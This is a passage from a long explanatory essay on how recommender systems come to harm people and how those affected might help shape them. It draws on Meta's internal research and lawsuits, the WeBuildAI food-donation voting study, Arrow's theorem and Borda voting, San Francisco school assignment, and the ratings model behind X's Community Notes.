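Executives now had the numbers. Bejar says that Sheryl Sandberg, a senior executive, replied with sympathy but no plan; that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, asked for a meeting; and that Zuckerberg never replied. Two years later, Bejar still could not find a way for a teenager to flag a message as an unwanted sexual advance. He told the Associated Press that executives knew about the harm and chose not to take steps that were "very doable" (Fortune, 2023).

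Meta denies ignoring this approach. In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a spokesman said the company had run such surveys before 2019 and acted on both surveys and prevalence. That may be true in general, but it doesn't explain the missing option for teenagers.

### What the court cases disclosed

Lawsuits have since made public much more of what Meta knew internally. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe its platforms were, MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports. The jurors found Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). In August a judge added $567 million and ordered changes to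 the platforms. Meta said it would appeal.

A second New Mexico case was not only about children. Jurors found that Meta had violated a consumer law 43.9 million times by misleading people about subjects that included misinformation, hate speech and their data (Hendricks, *Potential $219 billion penalty*, 2026). In October a judge set the penalty at $25 billion (Associated Press, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

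Some evidence of what Meta knew came from a federal trial in Oakland, where four states accused the company of designing its apps to hook children. One internal document described teenagers as "hooked", according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026). Another concerned Take a Break, a 2021 Instagram feature that suggested a pause after a set time. Around its launch, Instagram head Adam Mosseri wrote publicly that more than 90% of the people who used the feature kept it on. But at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). At those rates, about 16 in every 1,000 teenagers would have turned it on and kept it on. Mosseri agreed in court that Meta had never disclosed the 1.8% figure.

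The states also produced messages about a presentation on the harmful content that teenagers saw. In the messages, staff said Meta's lawyers had advised them to limit the data Mosseri saw, to reduce his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said, "This is all news to me," according to Law360's *'News To Me'*. ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026) reports that he told the court he couldn't recall ever encouraging people to bring him less information.

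If his account is accurate, "Meta knew" and "the head of Instagram didn't know" could both be true. The researchers had seen the harm, but the information didn't reach the person who could order a change, so hiring more observant researchers would not have helped.

The law may discourage companies from surveying users about harm. If courts punish companies for concealing what they knew, a company that never runs the survey has less to conceal. Negligence law weakens that incentive because it can also penalize a company for failing to take reasonable care. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman and her mother. Bejar proposes requiring companies to survey teenagers and publish the results. This would go further than the risk assessments European law requires, because every company would have to report the same figures.

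Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion about a week after the Oakland trial began, so the jury never weighed this evidence. The Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to daily time limits for children, limits on "like" counts and better parental controls.

### Blindness or money

The commercial explanation is that companies don't fix harms when doing so would cost too much. Bejar supported this at the Oakland trial, testifying that Meta had consistently put profit ahead of safety and that it makes no money when people step away from its apps.

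The history of Take a Break fits this well. When teenagers had to turn the pause on themselves, hardly any did, so it barely reduced their viewing time. Meta made it the default for them only in late 2024, after the states had sued. The firm daily limit, which would reduce viewing time the most, came with the settlement.

The missing option to flag unwanted advances is harder to explain this way. It would have cost little, and Bejar told the Senate in 2023 that his reforms would not significantly affect Meta's profits. His own explanation is that Meta's teams got staff and rewards for improving the numbers the company tracked. For Meta, he wrote, "a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist".

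But executives choose what to track. In Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, Bejar recalls that teams tried to set goals based on the harm people experienced, but those goals disappeared when senior executives reviewed them. The survey had measured the harm, but no one had to meet a target for reducing it. Money may have been the reason, or the executives may have trusted prevalence more, but the evidence doesn't show which.

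Many of these harms seem to begin through ignorance, and incentives seem to explain why some continue after people inside the company have found them. Incentives also contribute to the ignorance, because a company decides how much to spend on looking for harms and has little commercial reason to look for those that keep people scrolling.

The available cases probably overstate how often companies know about the harms they cause. Lawyers can obtain a survey only if somebody ran it, and Meta employed many researchers. A smaller company that never surveyed its users would leave no such record, even if its recommender did as much damage. Also, much of the evidence against Meta comes from former employees and from states seeking money.

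### When outsiders get it wrong

Twitter users had also complained that the software cropped pictures of women to show their bodies instead of their faces. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of women and 100 of men, and in each group no more than 3 crops missed the head. In both groups, those crops centred on things like the number on a sports shirt. Yee and colleagues describe this check as preliminary, and argue that such rates aren't enough to judge the software, because a single crop can demean the person in it.

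The 51% figure is also easy to misread. The 22 problems in Instagram's survey include seeing too many advertisements and feeling that too few people see one's posts, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all users suffer serious harm every week. The early data also overstated some harms. They suggested that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, but the researchers later revised this to 13%, which is still alarming.

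Newspapers reported in 2021 that Meta's research showed Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health. In notes added to the research slides, Facebook replied that the study recorded how users saw themselves and could not show that Instagram caused anything. On another set of slides, Facebook said a result did not represent Instagram's teenage users in general. These are fair points about method, but one note begins "Contrary to the objectives stated in this slide", so the company was also rejecting the slide's stated purpose.

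Outsiders' attention is also uneven. Most of the 2026 cases concern teenagers, who have parents, state officials and newspapers to speak for them. Other groups get less help. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, told the Senate in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that his research during the pandemic found Facebook's systems often removed religious posts by mistake, which led several faith groups to believe the company was persecuting them. The groups had noticed a real pattern but had no way to see its cause, which on his account was faulty detection software.

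Harms are therefore most likely to go unnoticed when they break no rule, when nobody can see them on a single screen, and when the people affected have no one to speak for them. Someone who never learns that a feed left her out may not know there is anything to complain about. The four best-documented cases all left some visible trace:

| Case | Who noticed first | How the company learned | What the company did | Unaware, or aware and inactive? |
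|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's photo cropping | Users, in September 2020 | Public posts and news coverage | Collected test photographs by November; its researchers advised dropping the method in May 2021 | Apparently unaware |
| Misidentified celebrities, at a company that Holstein and colleagues do not name | Customers | Complaints | Tried to add photographs, but staff could not recognize the people | Unaware at first, then unable to fix it easily |
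| Bad experiences on Instagram | Users, including Bejar's daughter | Internal research and the 2021 survey | Still had no option to flag unwanted advances in September 2023, according to Bejar | Aware and largely inactive, according to Bejar; Meta disputes this |
| Low use of Take a Break | Meta's staff | Its own usage figures | Made the feature the default for teenagers in late 2024, about three years after launch | Aware, and slow to act |

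## Does participation change what a system does?

Users or customers were the first to notice most of these harms, but they had no say in what the companies did next. Participatory design would give them a say, which could improve the system or just make people feel better about it. Finding out which requires letting the people affected shape a ranking rule and then measuring what the rule does, and very few researchers have done this.

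Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe an early attempt in *WeBuildAI*. They spent a year working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. When a donor calls, a dispatcher chooses an organization, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher has to place more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient, including organizations they remembered from recent deliveries, and 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations.

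The non-profit wanted software that would rank the organizations for each donation and show the dispatcher the top twelve. Someone had to decide how the ranking should weigh fairness against driving time. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest organization would shorten the volunteers' drives but send less food to poor neighbourhoods.

### How 23 participants built a ranking rule

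The participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers and six donors, counting a couple who volunteered together as one. They built the rule in six steps:

1. The researchers chose the factors, using earlier interviews with people involved in the service. They kept those that came up most often and had reliable data: travel time, the recipient's size, local poverty, income and access to fresh food, the time since the last donation, the number of recent donations, and whether the food was a common type.
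2. Each participant looked at 40–50 random pairs of possible recipients and said which should get the donation.
3. Software used these choices to estimate how much weight the participant gave each factor.
4. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule themselves, by assigning points to each factor.
5. These 15 compared their two models without being told which was which, and picked the one that better represented their beliefs.
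6. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the available organizations, and a vote combines the rankings.

The model in the third step is linear, a weighted sum like a feed's ranking score. Suppose someone's choices imply a weight of 0.6 on poverty and −0.5 on travel time, with both factors scaled from 0 to 1. A pantry that scores 0.8 for poverty and 0.6 for travel time gets 0.48 − 0.30 = 0.18. A pantry in a richer area close to the donor scores 0.2 for poverty and 0.1 for travel time and gets 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07, so the first pantry ranks higher.

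Fourteen participants judged 50 new pairs to test their models. On average, the learned models matched about 83% of their answers and the handwritten rules about 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten of the 15 participants chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. For the eight people who had left the study earlier, the vote used their learned models.

Some participants chose between models for reasons other than accuracy. The director of a shelter and food pantry picked his handwritten rule, which matched 76% of his answers, over a learned model that matched 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles and distrusted his own case-by-case choices. A staff member's handwritten rule favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs, she thought about day-to-day operations and gave more weight to travel time. She chose the learned model because she considered travel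 time and the date of the last donation more important in practice.

The same conflict between stated and revealed preferences arises with feeds, but here the participants could see both versions and choose. This case also shows how much influence the researchers kept. If they had asked only for handwritten rules, this staff member's model, one of the three most powerful in the vote, would have given more weight to poverty.

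### The vote

The researchers combined the rankings with the Borda rule, under which an option gets one point for every option ranked below it. With m options, the option in position k gets m − k points. Lee and colleagues give an example with two voters and three options, a, b and c:

| Voter's ranking | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1: a, b, c | 2 | 1 | 0 |
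| Voter 2: b, c, a | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Each voter has a different favourite, but b wins because Voter 1 ranks it second while Voter 2 ranks a last. Lee and colleagues chose this rule because it is fairly simple and works well with imprecise estimates of what people want, though every voting rule has some failures. Participants liked that every organization got a score. Three had trouble thinking of any alternative, so their approval is weak evidence that they would have chosen the rule themselves.

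All but one participant thought that some groups should have more votes than others. Averaging their proposals gave the following shares:

| Group | Share of votes | Models | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organizations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

Each staff member's model counted about eight times as much as each donor's. Participants gave the staff the most votes because staff run the service and know the whole system. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the fewest because donors have no part in the process once the food leaves the building.

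These shares leave the operator with a lot of power. In a choice between two organizations, if the staff's models all ranked one first and everyone else's ranked the other first, the staff would lose by 46 to 54. With the donors' votes as well, they would win by 57 to 43. A social media company that gave its own employees 46% of the votes would look self-serving. The arrangement at 412 Food Rescue is easier to defend because the other groups agreed to it, although the staff also helped set the shares.

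### The test on past donations

Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had placed over five months in 2018. For each donation, they removed organizations that didn't take that type of food or weren't open long enough, and let the algorithm choose from the rest.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per organization | 68 | 42 |
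| Share of donations going to the half of organizations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Most donations to a single organization | 59 | 20 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |

The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 if every organization gets the same number of donations to 100 if one organization gets them all. Choosing recipients at random gave an index of 32, so the algorithm removed most of the avoidable inequality. Unlike random selection, the algorithm also favoured poorer areas.

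These are large improvements, and the algorithm achieved them without sacrificing one goal for another. Food went to poorer areas and travelled a shorter distance. But this also means that the dispatchers had been doing worse on both fairness and efficiency, rather than balancing them differently, probably because nobody can compare hundreds of organizations while answering the phone.

The test was a simulation that assumed the chosen organization would accept the donation and a volunteer would drive it there. Dispatchers could not assume either. They may have arranged some of their longer trips because a nearer pantry was full or did not answer the phone. If so, the algorithm's advantage would be smaller in practice.

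### Participation or automation

The test also changed two things at once. The dispatchers worked from memory, while the software considered every eligible organization and used ratings from 23 participants. Any sensible formula might have done better than the dispatchers. To isolate the effect of participation, the researchers would have needed to run the same donations through a formula that a designer wrote alone. They could also have used only the three staff models. If those had produced nearly the same allocation as the full algorithm, most of the improvement would have come from applying the staff's priorities consistently.

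There is some reason to suspect this. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the choices of 19 of the participants. They mostly agreed on whether a factor should count for or against an option, but disagreed on how much. For example, everyone's models favoured higher-poverty areas, but some gave poverty far more weight. The paper found deeper disagreement in two other datasets, one about which people a self-driving car should spare and the other about chatbot answers, where participants often wanted opposite things.

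Food rescue is therefore an easy case for a vote, because a compromise between a large weight and a small one gives everybody something. Many arguments about feeds are harder to settle this way. Someone who wants to see the false stories her relatives are reading and someone who wants to avoid them entirely disagree about whether the weight on those stories should be positive or negative. But participation has little room to change a system when everyone already agrees on the basics, so it could change a feed more, for better or worse.

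The strongest evidence that participation itself contributed something is what staff learned about travel time. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and one gave a recipient's needs as much weight as the drive. One staff member concluded that "you end up hearing from the people who care". The staff's assumption had the same weakness as user reports, since volunteers who don't mind driving have no reason to call and say so. Staff also learned that they disagreed with each other about whether to favour mid-sized or larger organizations, and about how much poverty should count.

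But an ordinary survey of volunteers could have corrected the mistake about driving. The study shows that the staff lacked information, which is a reason to ask people what they want, but it doesn't show that the volunteers also needed votes.

Participants generally said that taking part made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust in it. Eight also became more sympathetic towards 412 Food Rescue, in some cases because they now knew how hard the decisions were. But one volunteer trusted the organization less after she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors she cared about most. These reactions matter to an organization that depends on volunteers, but they are poor evidence of the algorithm's quality, because people can come to trust a bad system that they helped to build.

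### The people who ate the food

The recipients in the study were employees of pantries, shelters and similar organizations. The people who ate the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually didn't know where the food came from or how the service worked, and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Employees who knew the clients spoke for them.

This is a practical solution, but the two groups' interests can differ. A pantry manager may prefer large, regular deliveries that are easy to store, while a client without a kitchen needs food that is ready to eat. The factors included whether the food was a common type, but not whether it suited the people who would receive it. Kiva's borrowers were missing from its fairness workshops for similar reasons, and in both projects the people with the most at stake were the hardest to reach.

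All but one of the participants were white, and the average household income of those who reported it was $65,700. Lee and colleagues recruited by emailing 412 Food Rescue's contacts and accepted people roughly in the order they replied. Volunteering for the non-profit already requires a car and free time. The researchers planned to recruit more people from minority groups and to include clients in the next version.

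### What happened to the algorithm

Lee and colleagues also planned to put the algorithm into use, but this apparently never happened, at least not in the form that participants built. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, dispatchers at the organizations that use its platform, including 412 Food Rescue, were still routing every donation in 2023.

In 2024 the platform introduced a tool called Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee, who led the WeBuildAI study. It removes organizations that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest higher if they are close to the donor or haven't received anything for a while. Food Rescue Hero doesn't mention individual models or a vote.

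An organization moves up this list based on distance and time since the last donation, the two factors that 412 Food Rescue's staff weighted most heavily in the study. The list doesn't use the poverty and income figures that other participants cared about. Food Rescue Hero says it would like to add data on food insecurity, but that the data have gaps in some of the areas it serves. That explanation is reasonable, and the similarity to the staff's models may be a coincidence. Still, the participants influenced the rule only while the research project lasted.

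The newer tool also weakens the case that participation produced the fairer distribution. Food Rescue Hero reports that after a few months more food was going to organizations that had previously received little. It gives no figures and has an interest in reporting success. But if the claim is true, a simple formula without voting achieved at least part of the improvement seen in the WeBuildAI simulation.

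412 Food Rescue seems willing to use researchers' software. *RescueLens*, by Raman, Tang and colleagues, describes a language model that the organization has used since May 2025 to sort volunteers' comments and identify donors and recipients who cause repeated problems. This lets volunteers be heard but doesn't give them a vote. One organizer told the researchers that the network now has about 800 recipients and 500 donors. Eight recipient models from the original study could hardly represent it today, so a voting system like that study's would need new participants and updated models every few years.

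*Automating Food Drop*, a 2024 study of a programme that matches truckloads of rejected food with food banks, also found donations concentrated among a few recipients. To address this, the researchers chose the matching rule themselves. Nobody seems to have compared an expert's rule with a participants' rule on the same donations.

### Design choices by the public and by researchers

Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct comparison in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*. They asked visitors to a music website how to build a model that predicts whether Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. Authorities might use such a model to decide where to run information campaigns, so mistakes could leave some communities out. The case was hypothetical, and visitors came mainly for a game in which they guessed whether AI had composed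 a piece of music.

Participants faced up to eight decisions. Four were about the model: which racial and ethnic groups to keep in the training data (511 possible combinations), whether to use race and sex as inputs (4 options), how to process income (4), and whether to use a simple or a complex method (2). Simson and colleagues built all 16,352 models that these options allow. The other decisions were about how to judge a model's fairness.

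One study compared the answers of 517 people with shortcuts common in fairness research. Of 59 published studies that used a well-known dataset about criminal defendants, 38 had dropped some racial groups, often to simplify the analysis. About half of the participants kept every group. The participants' most popular way of judging fairness compared all the groups separately, while 53 of the 59 studies had reduced race to two categories.

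Hardly any of the 16,352 models improved on the participants' favourite in accuracy or fairness without doing worse on the other. On this evidence, people with no training can make technical choices at least as good as those produced by some common professional habits.

The comparison slightly overstates how well the participants did. Of the 59 studies, 21 (36%) kept all the groups, so the gap between the researchers and the public on that question is modest. The participants' second most popular choice was to use data only from white people, which would have been worse than most professional practice. Simson and colleagues suspect that the wording of the introduction led some people to choose it. They also scored the models with the evaluation method that most participants had preferred. They had good independent reasons for using it, but a different method might have given a different model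 the best score.

Also, no group of experts answered the same questions. The published studies used different data for a different purpose, and a researcher who takes a shortcut in a paper might be more careful with a system that affects people's health insurance. The participants were not a sample of the public, and many skipped questions. Those who chose between two definitions of fairness split almost evenly, so a designer who wanted to follow their wishes would still have had to decide which one to use.

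Participants were more likely to keep a racial group in the data if they belonged to it, which supports the argument about designers' blind spots. The effect was small compared with the general tendency to include many groups, but a team drawn from one group would presumably be slightly more likely to leave out the others.

Some studies isolate the effect of a jointly designed rule better. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), participants chose which projects to fund, partly as individuals and partly in groups. A rule that participants helped design then combined these choices. It funded more and smaller projects than rules that counted only individual choices or only group choices. Because the researchers applied all the rules to the same choices, the difference in results must come from the rules. But they didn't ask experts to design a competing rule, and such a rule might have been just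 as good.

### What a decisive trial would compare

The study proposed earlier, in which teams of designers build feeds from the same posts and the same predictions, could also test participation. The researchers would randomly assign each team to one of three ways of working:

| Type of team | Who provides information | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Designers alone | Designers | Designers |
| Designers with user research | Designers, users, creators and people whom posts are about | Designers |
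| Mixed team | The same people | All of them together |

Every team would get the same time, money and software, so automation could not explain the differences between them. Comparing the first two types would show whether listening to people changes the feed. Comparing the last two would show whether sharing the decision changes it further, which the WeBuildAI study could not establish. The second type resembles a project described by Stanford University (2026), in which researchers interviewed staff at the charity Feeding America and its food banks before trying to improve the charity's recommender.

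The trial would need many teams. A platform could measure each feed's effects precisely by showing it to a million people, but with only one team of each type, it could not tell the effect of participation from the effect of one persuasive team member. By the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation between teams takes 16 teams of each type, and detecting half that difference takes 64. To save money, the platform could have the teams first write rules for a simulation, then run a random selection of those rules with real users.

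Choosing the measures is harder, because each team will probably do well on whatever it decided to optimize. So the researchers should settle on a list of outcomes before the teams start, using suggestions from designers, users, creators and non-users. The list could include hostility, the variety of creators who reach an audience, users' opinions of a month of recommendations, and harm to people named in posts. People could also compare the feeds side by side without knowing which team built each one.

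Some of these effects would not appear if the platform assigned individual users to feeds at random. A musician's listeners would be spread across all the feeds, so no one could tell from her income which feed was better for her. Assigning whole towns or communities would help, but the trial would need many of them. The trial should also last for months, to catch slower effects such as changes in whom people follow.

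Finally, the platform would have to promise to run every lawful rule for the whole trial, even if it reduced advertising revenue. Otherwise managers could drop the expensive rules, and the mixed teams would have no more power than the teams that only did research. Few large companies would agree. Bluesky may be a better place to start because it allows third-party feeds. However, people who choose to subscribe to an experimental feed are not typical users.

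If the mixed teams produced better feeds than designers who had interviewed the same people, companies would have a practical reason to share decisions. If the feeds were equally good, good research would be enough to get the product right, and fairness would be the only reason to share decisions.

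## Can conflicting values be combined fairly?

Before a mixed team's votes can shape a feed, someone has to decide who gets a vote, which options go on the ballot and how to combine the votes. Any of these choices can change the result, even if nobody changes their mind. At 412 Food Rescue, participants proposed how many votes each group should have, but the researchers picked the factors and the voting rule.

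### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Suppose three people are choosing between a feed that favours friends (A), one that favours news (B) and one that favours entertainment (C). The first person ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every option loses to another by majority vote. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore picks the winner. If they vote on A against B first, A wins and then loses to C, but if they start with B against C, B wins and then loses to A.

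The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules have similar trouble. He set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains in detail. In plain words:

1. The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
2. It always produces a collective ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
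4. There is no one person whose preferences always prevail.
5. The collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no rule based on rankings meets all five conditions, so whoever picks the rule for a recommender must decide which condition to give up, and may have to give up more than one. Some political theorists draw a broader conclusion, that "the will of the people" is an illusion. The theorem doesn't show that all rules are equally bad, and it doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where a simple majority vote meets every condition.

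The first condition is often stricter than necessary. Suppose five people are voting on the penalty for hostile posts. Their ideal penalties are 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 2, and each person likes a penalty less the further it is from their ideal. The middle value, 0.5, beats every other penalty in a majority vote. If the person who wants 2 demands 20 instead, the middle value stays at 0.5, while the average rises from 0.66 to 4.26. But a feed has many weights, and circles can return when people vote on several at once. Voting on one weight at a time avoids the circles but brings back the risk that sensible rules will cancel each other out.

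Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to collect ratings, as many platforms already do. A rule that orders options by their median rating satisfies all five conditions, once the conditions are reworded for ratings. This works only if people use the scale in the same way. If one person's "very harmful" is another's "a bit rude", a result closely related to Arrow's applies.

### How an added option changes the winner

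Suppose five people are choosing between leaving hostile posts where they are (X) and demoting them (Y). Three prefer X and two prefer Y. Under the Borda rule, which gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it, X wins 3 to 2.

Now someone adds option Z, which demotes hostile posts with a cheaper classifier that makes more mistakes. Everyone ranks Z just below Y.

| Voters | Ranking | Points for X | Points for Y | Points for Z |
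|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | X, Y, Z | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two people | Y, Z, X | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Y now wins, although Z is nobody's first choice and nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Z helps Y because Y's two supporters now rank Y two places above X, while X's three supporters still rank X only one place above Y.

Strictly speaking, Arrow's fifth condition concerns what happens when people change their rankings while the options stay fixed. The Borda rule breaks that condition too. If Z stays on the ballot and the two people who prefer Y move Z to last place, X wins by 8 to 7. So those two people have a reason to rank Z above X, whatever they really think of Z. Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the rule in the 18th century, reportedly answered this objection by saying that his scheme was meant for honest people.

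Whoever drafts the options can therefore change the result without casting a vote. A company can help the option it prefers, whether that is the penalty or the current feed, by adding a slightly worse version of it. Designers could also do this unintentionally by listing several versions of the idea they have thought about most. An option that nobody on the drafting team has thought of can't win, so the result still depends on who identifies the problems.

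### When the best option is missing

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) describes how this happened with schools in San Francisco. From 2011, families could rank any of the district's 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm assigned children to satisfy those rankings as far as places allowed. The district hoped for fairer access and more diverse classrooms. Instead, the system made segregation worse, and by 2018 the district's board had voted to redesign it.

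Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and studied the district's documents. They question three of the system's assumptions, which any method of collecting preferences may share.

The system assumed that families already had fixed preferences, but parents spent a lot of time forming theirs, often by asking other parents. White, better-off parents said their friends favoured a few "best" schools, which often had more white, better-off pupils. Preferences can also change while researchers are collecting them. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), someone who worked on a system for allocating resources reported that many participants had very different priorities by the end of the process.

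It also treated a ranking as a full account of what matters to a family. But a parent without a car may rank a nearby school first because no bus goes to the one she would prefer. Families also couldn't use a ranking of existing schools to ask for good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, which the district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted so that children wouldn't have to leave their communities to find them.

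Finally, it assumed that satisfying individual preferences is good for the group. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated. The district gave priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools. Most of those eligible got their first choice, but many still went to under-served schools. Robertson and Salehi conclude that satisfying preferences can hinder justice.

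The algorithm didn't create the unequal schools, and no other algorithm could have made them equal. The case carries over to feeds fairly well, because places near the top of a feed are scarce, as places at good schools are. If listeners can only rank playlists that all favour famous artists, their votes will not help a new musician, however carefully someone counts them.

The natural response is to let people shape the options before they vote, for example through public assemblies. Robertson and Salehi similarly suggest that a community could discuss which factors to include, such as distance or language programmes, and families could then say how much they care about each. Technical experts would still be useful. In 2014, district officials rejected a proposed change to the priority rules after a doctoral student showed them a simulation in which it made access less fair.

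Discussion can also reduce the problem Arrow identified. If it leads people to see a dispute as a question of how much of one thing to have, their preferences may line up as they did for the hostility penalty, and there is some evidence that this happens. Someone eventually has to close the list of options, so a reasonable safeguard is to let any participant add an option until a fixed date and have the group merge near-duplicates before the vote.

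### Ranking by agreement across a divide

X's Community Notes takes a different approach, which requires support from more than one side. Users write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The system doesn't rank the feed, but researchers have proposed using the same idea in recommenders.

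Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the paper in which Twitter's researchers introduced the method, predict each rating as follows:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is. The factors are the positions of raters and notes on a line, which the software estimates from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics. The product of a rater's factor and a note's factor is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the helpfulness that generosity and viewpoint don't explain.

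In an invented example, the overall mean is 0.2, all raters have an intercept of 0, and raters on the two sides have factors of 1 and −1. Ninety people from one side rate note A helpful (1), and ten from the other side rate it unhelpful (0), so its average rating is 0.9. A note factor of 0.5 and a note intercept of 0.3 fit these ratings exactly, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. Note B has a lower average rating, 0.8, because 80% of raters on each side find it helpful. Its factor is 0 because both sides rate it alike, and its intercept is 0.6. X shows a note only if its intercept is at least 0.40, so it would show B and hold back A.

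The software also penalizes large values when it fits the model, with intercepts penalized five times as heavily as factors, so it attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty works like about nine extra ratings of zero. A note whose intercept would eventually settle at 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one that would settle at 0.5 needs 36.

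### How well it works

The published notes seem to reduce engagement with the posts they are attached to. In Twitter's own experiments, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost those posts. Later studies that Laprevotte cites found that notes cut reposts by 45–62%. Wojcik and colleagues also compared the method with a rule that chose notes when at least 84% of raters found them helpful. Republicans and Democrats both found the notes the new method chose more helpful, and the improvement was larger among Republicans.

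But X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. By then most misleading posts are well past their peak. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that a note cuts reposts by about half if it appears within 12 hours, and by less than a tenth after about 48 hours.

Many good notes may just need more ratings. Laprevotte found that, of 529,847 notes that had failed only the intercept test, about a third would pass if further ratings resembled those they already had. He proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for at least five notes that X published earlier. In a replay of past ratings, this added 35,945 notes to X's 91,670. Randomly chosen raters liked the additions about as much as the notes that only X's system had published, though less than X's published notes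 as a whole. The change would also make it easier for a few accounts acting together to get a note published, so X would have to weigh faster publication against that risk.

### What a preference for agreement leaves out

Requiring agreement across groups favours some subjects over others. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. Both sides dislike fraud, so notes about it pass more easily, while posts on the most divisive subjects usually go without a correction.

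The result also depends on which divide the model measures. X's model measures one, which roughly matches left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that split people least along the second divide and 11.7% of those that split them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether a note should have to bridge both divides or only one, which is a value judgement.

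A simpler problem for small communities is that their notes can attract too few ratings. X published 7.8% of Greek-language notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes, mainly because the Greek notes attracted about half as many ratings. Adjusting for the number of ratings eliminated the gap.

Rewarding agreement can also change how people rate. In September 2022 the programme began tying contributors' right to write notes to how often their ratings matched the final outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters in the smaller camp then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained in it moved closer to the centre. Compared with other raters, they also gave 7.5 percentage points less of their attention to controversial notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues call their topic comparisons descriptive, so other changes at the time may explain part of this. They suggest giving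 more weight to raters who judge consistently, even when those raters disagree with the majority.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that contributors and notes became less polarized after the programme replaced majority voting with cross-group agreement. This may be because people started writing fairer notes, or because those in the minority learned to hide their disagreement. It is hard to tell which from ratings alone.

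Agreement between opponents is at least some evidence that a factual correction is right, but it is a weaker guide to what deserves attention. If social media had existed in 1955, a post supporting the Montgomery bus boycott would hardly have won approval from both sides in Alabama, and a feed that ranked by cross-group agreement would have shown it to few people.

### Protecting a minimum

Another approach gives minorities some protection even when most voters oppose it. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022) suggests a rule for articles that may harm a particular group. A platform could act if a majority of that group and at least 25% of all voters wanted it to. This rule protects only groups that someone has already recognized as at risk.

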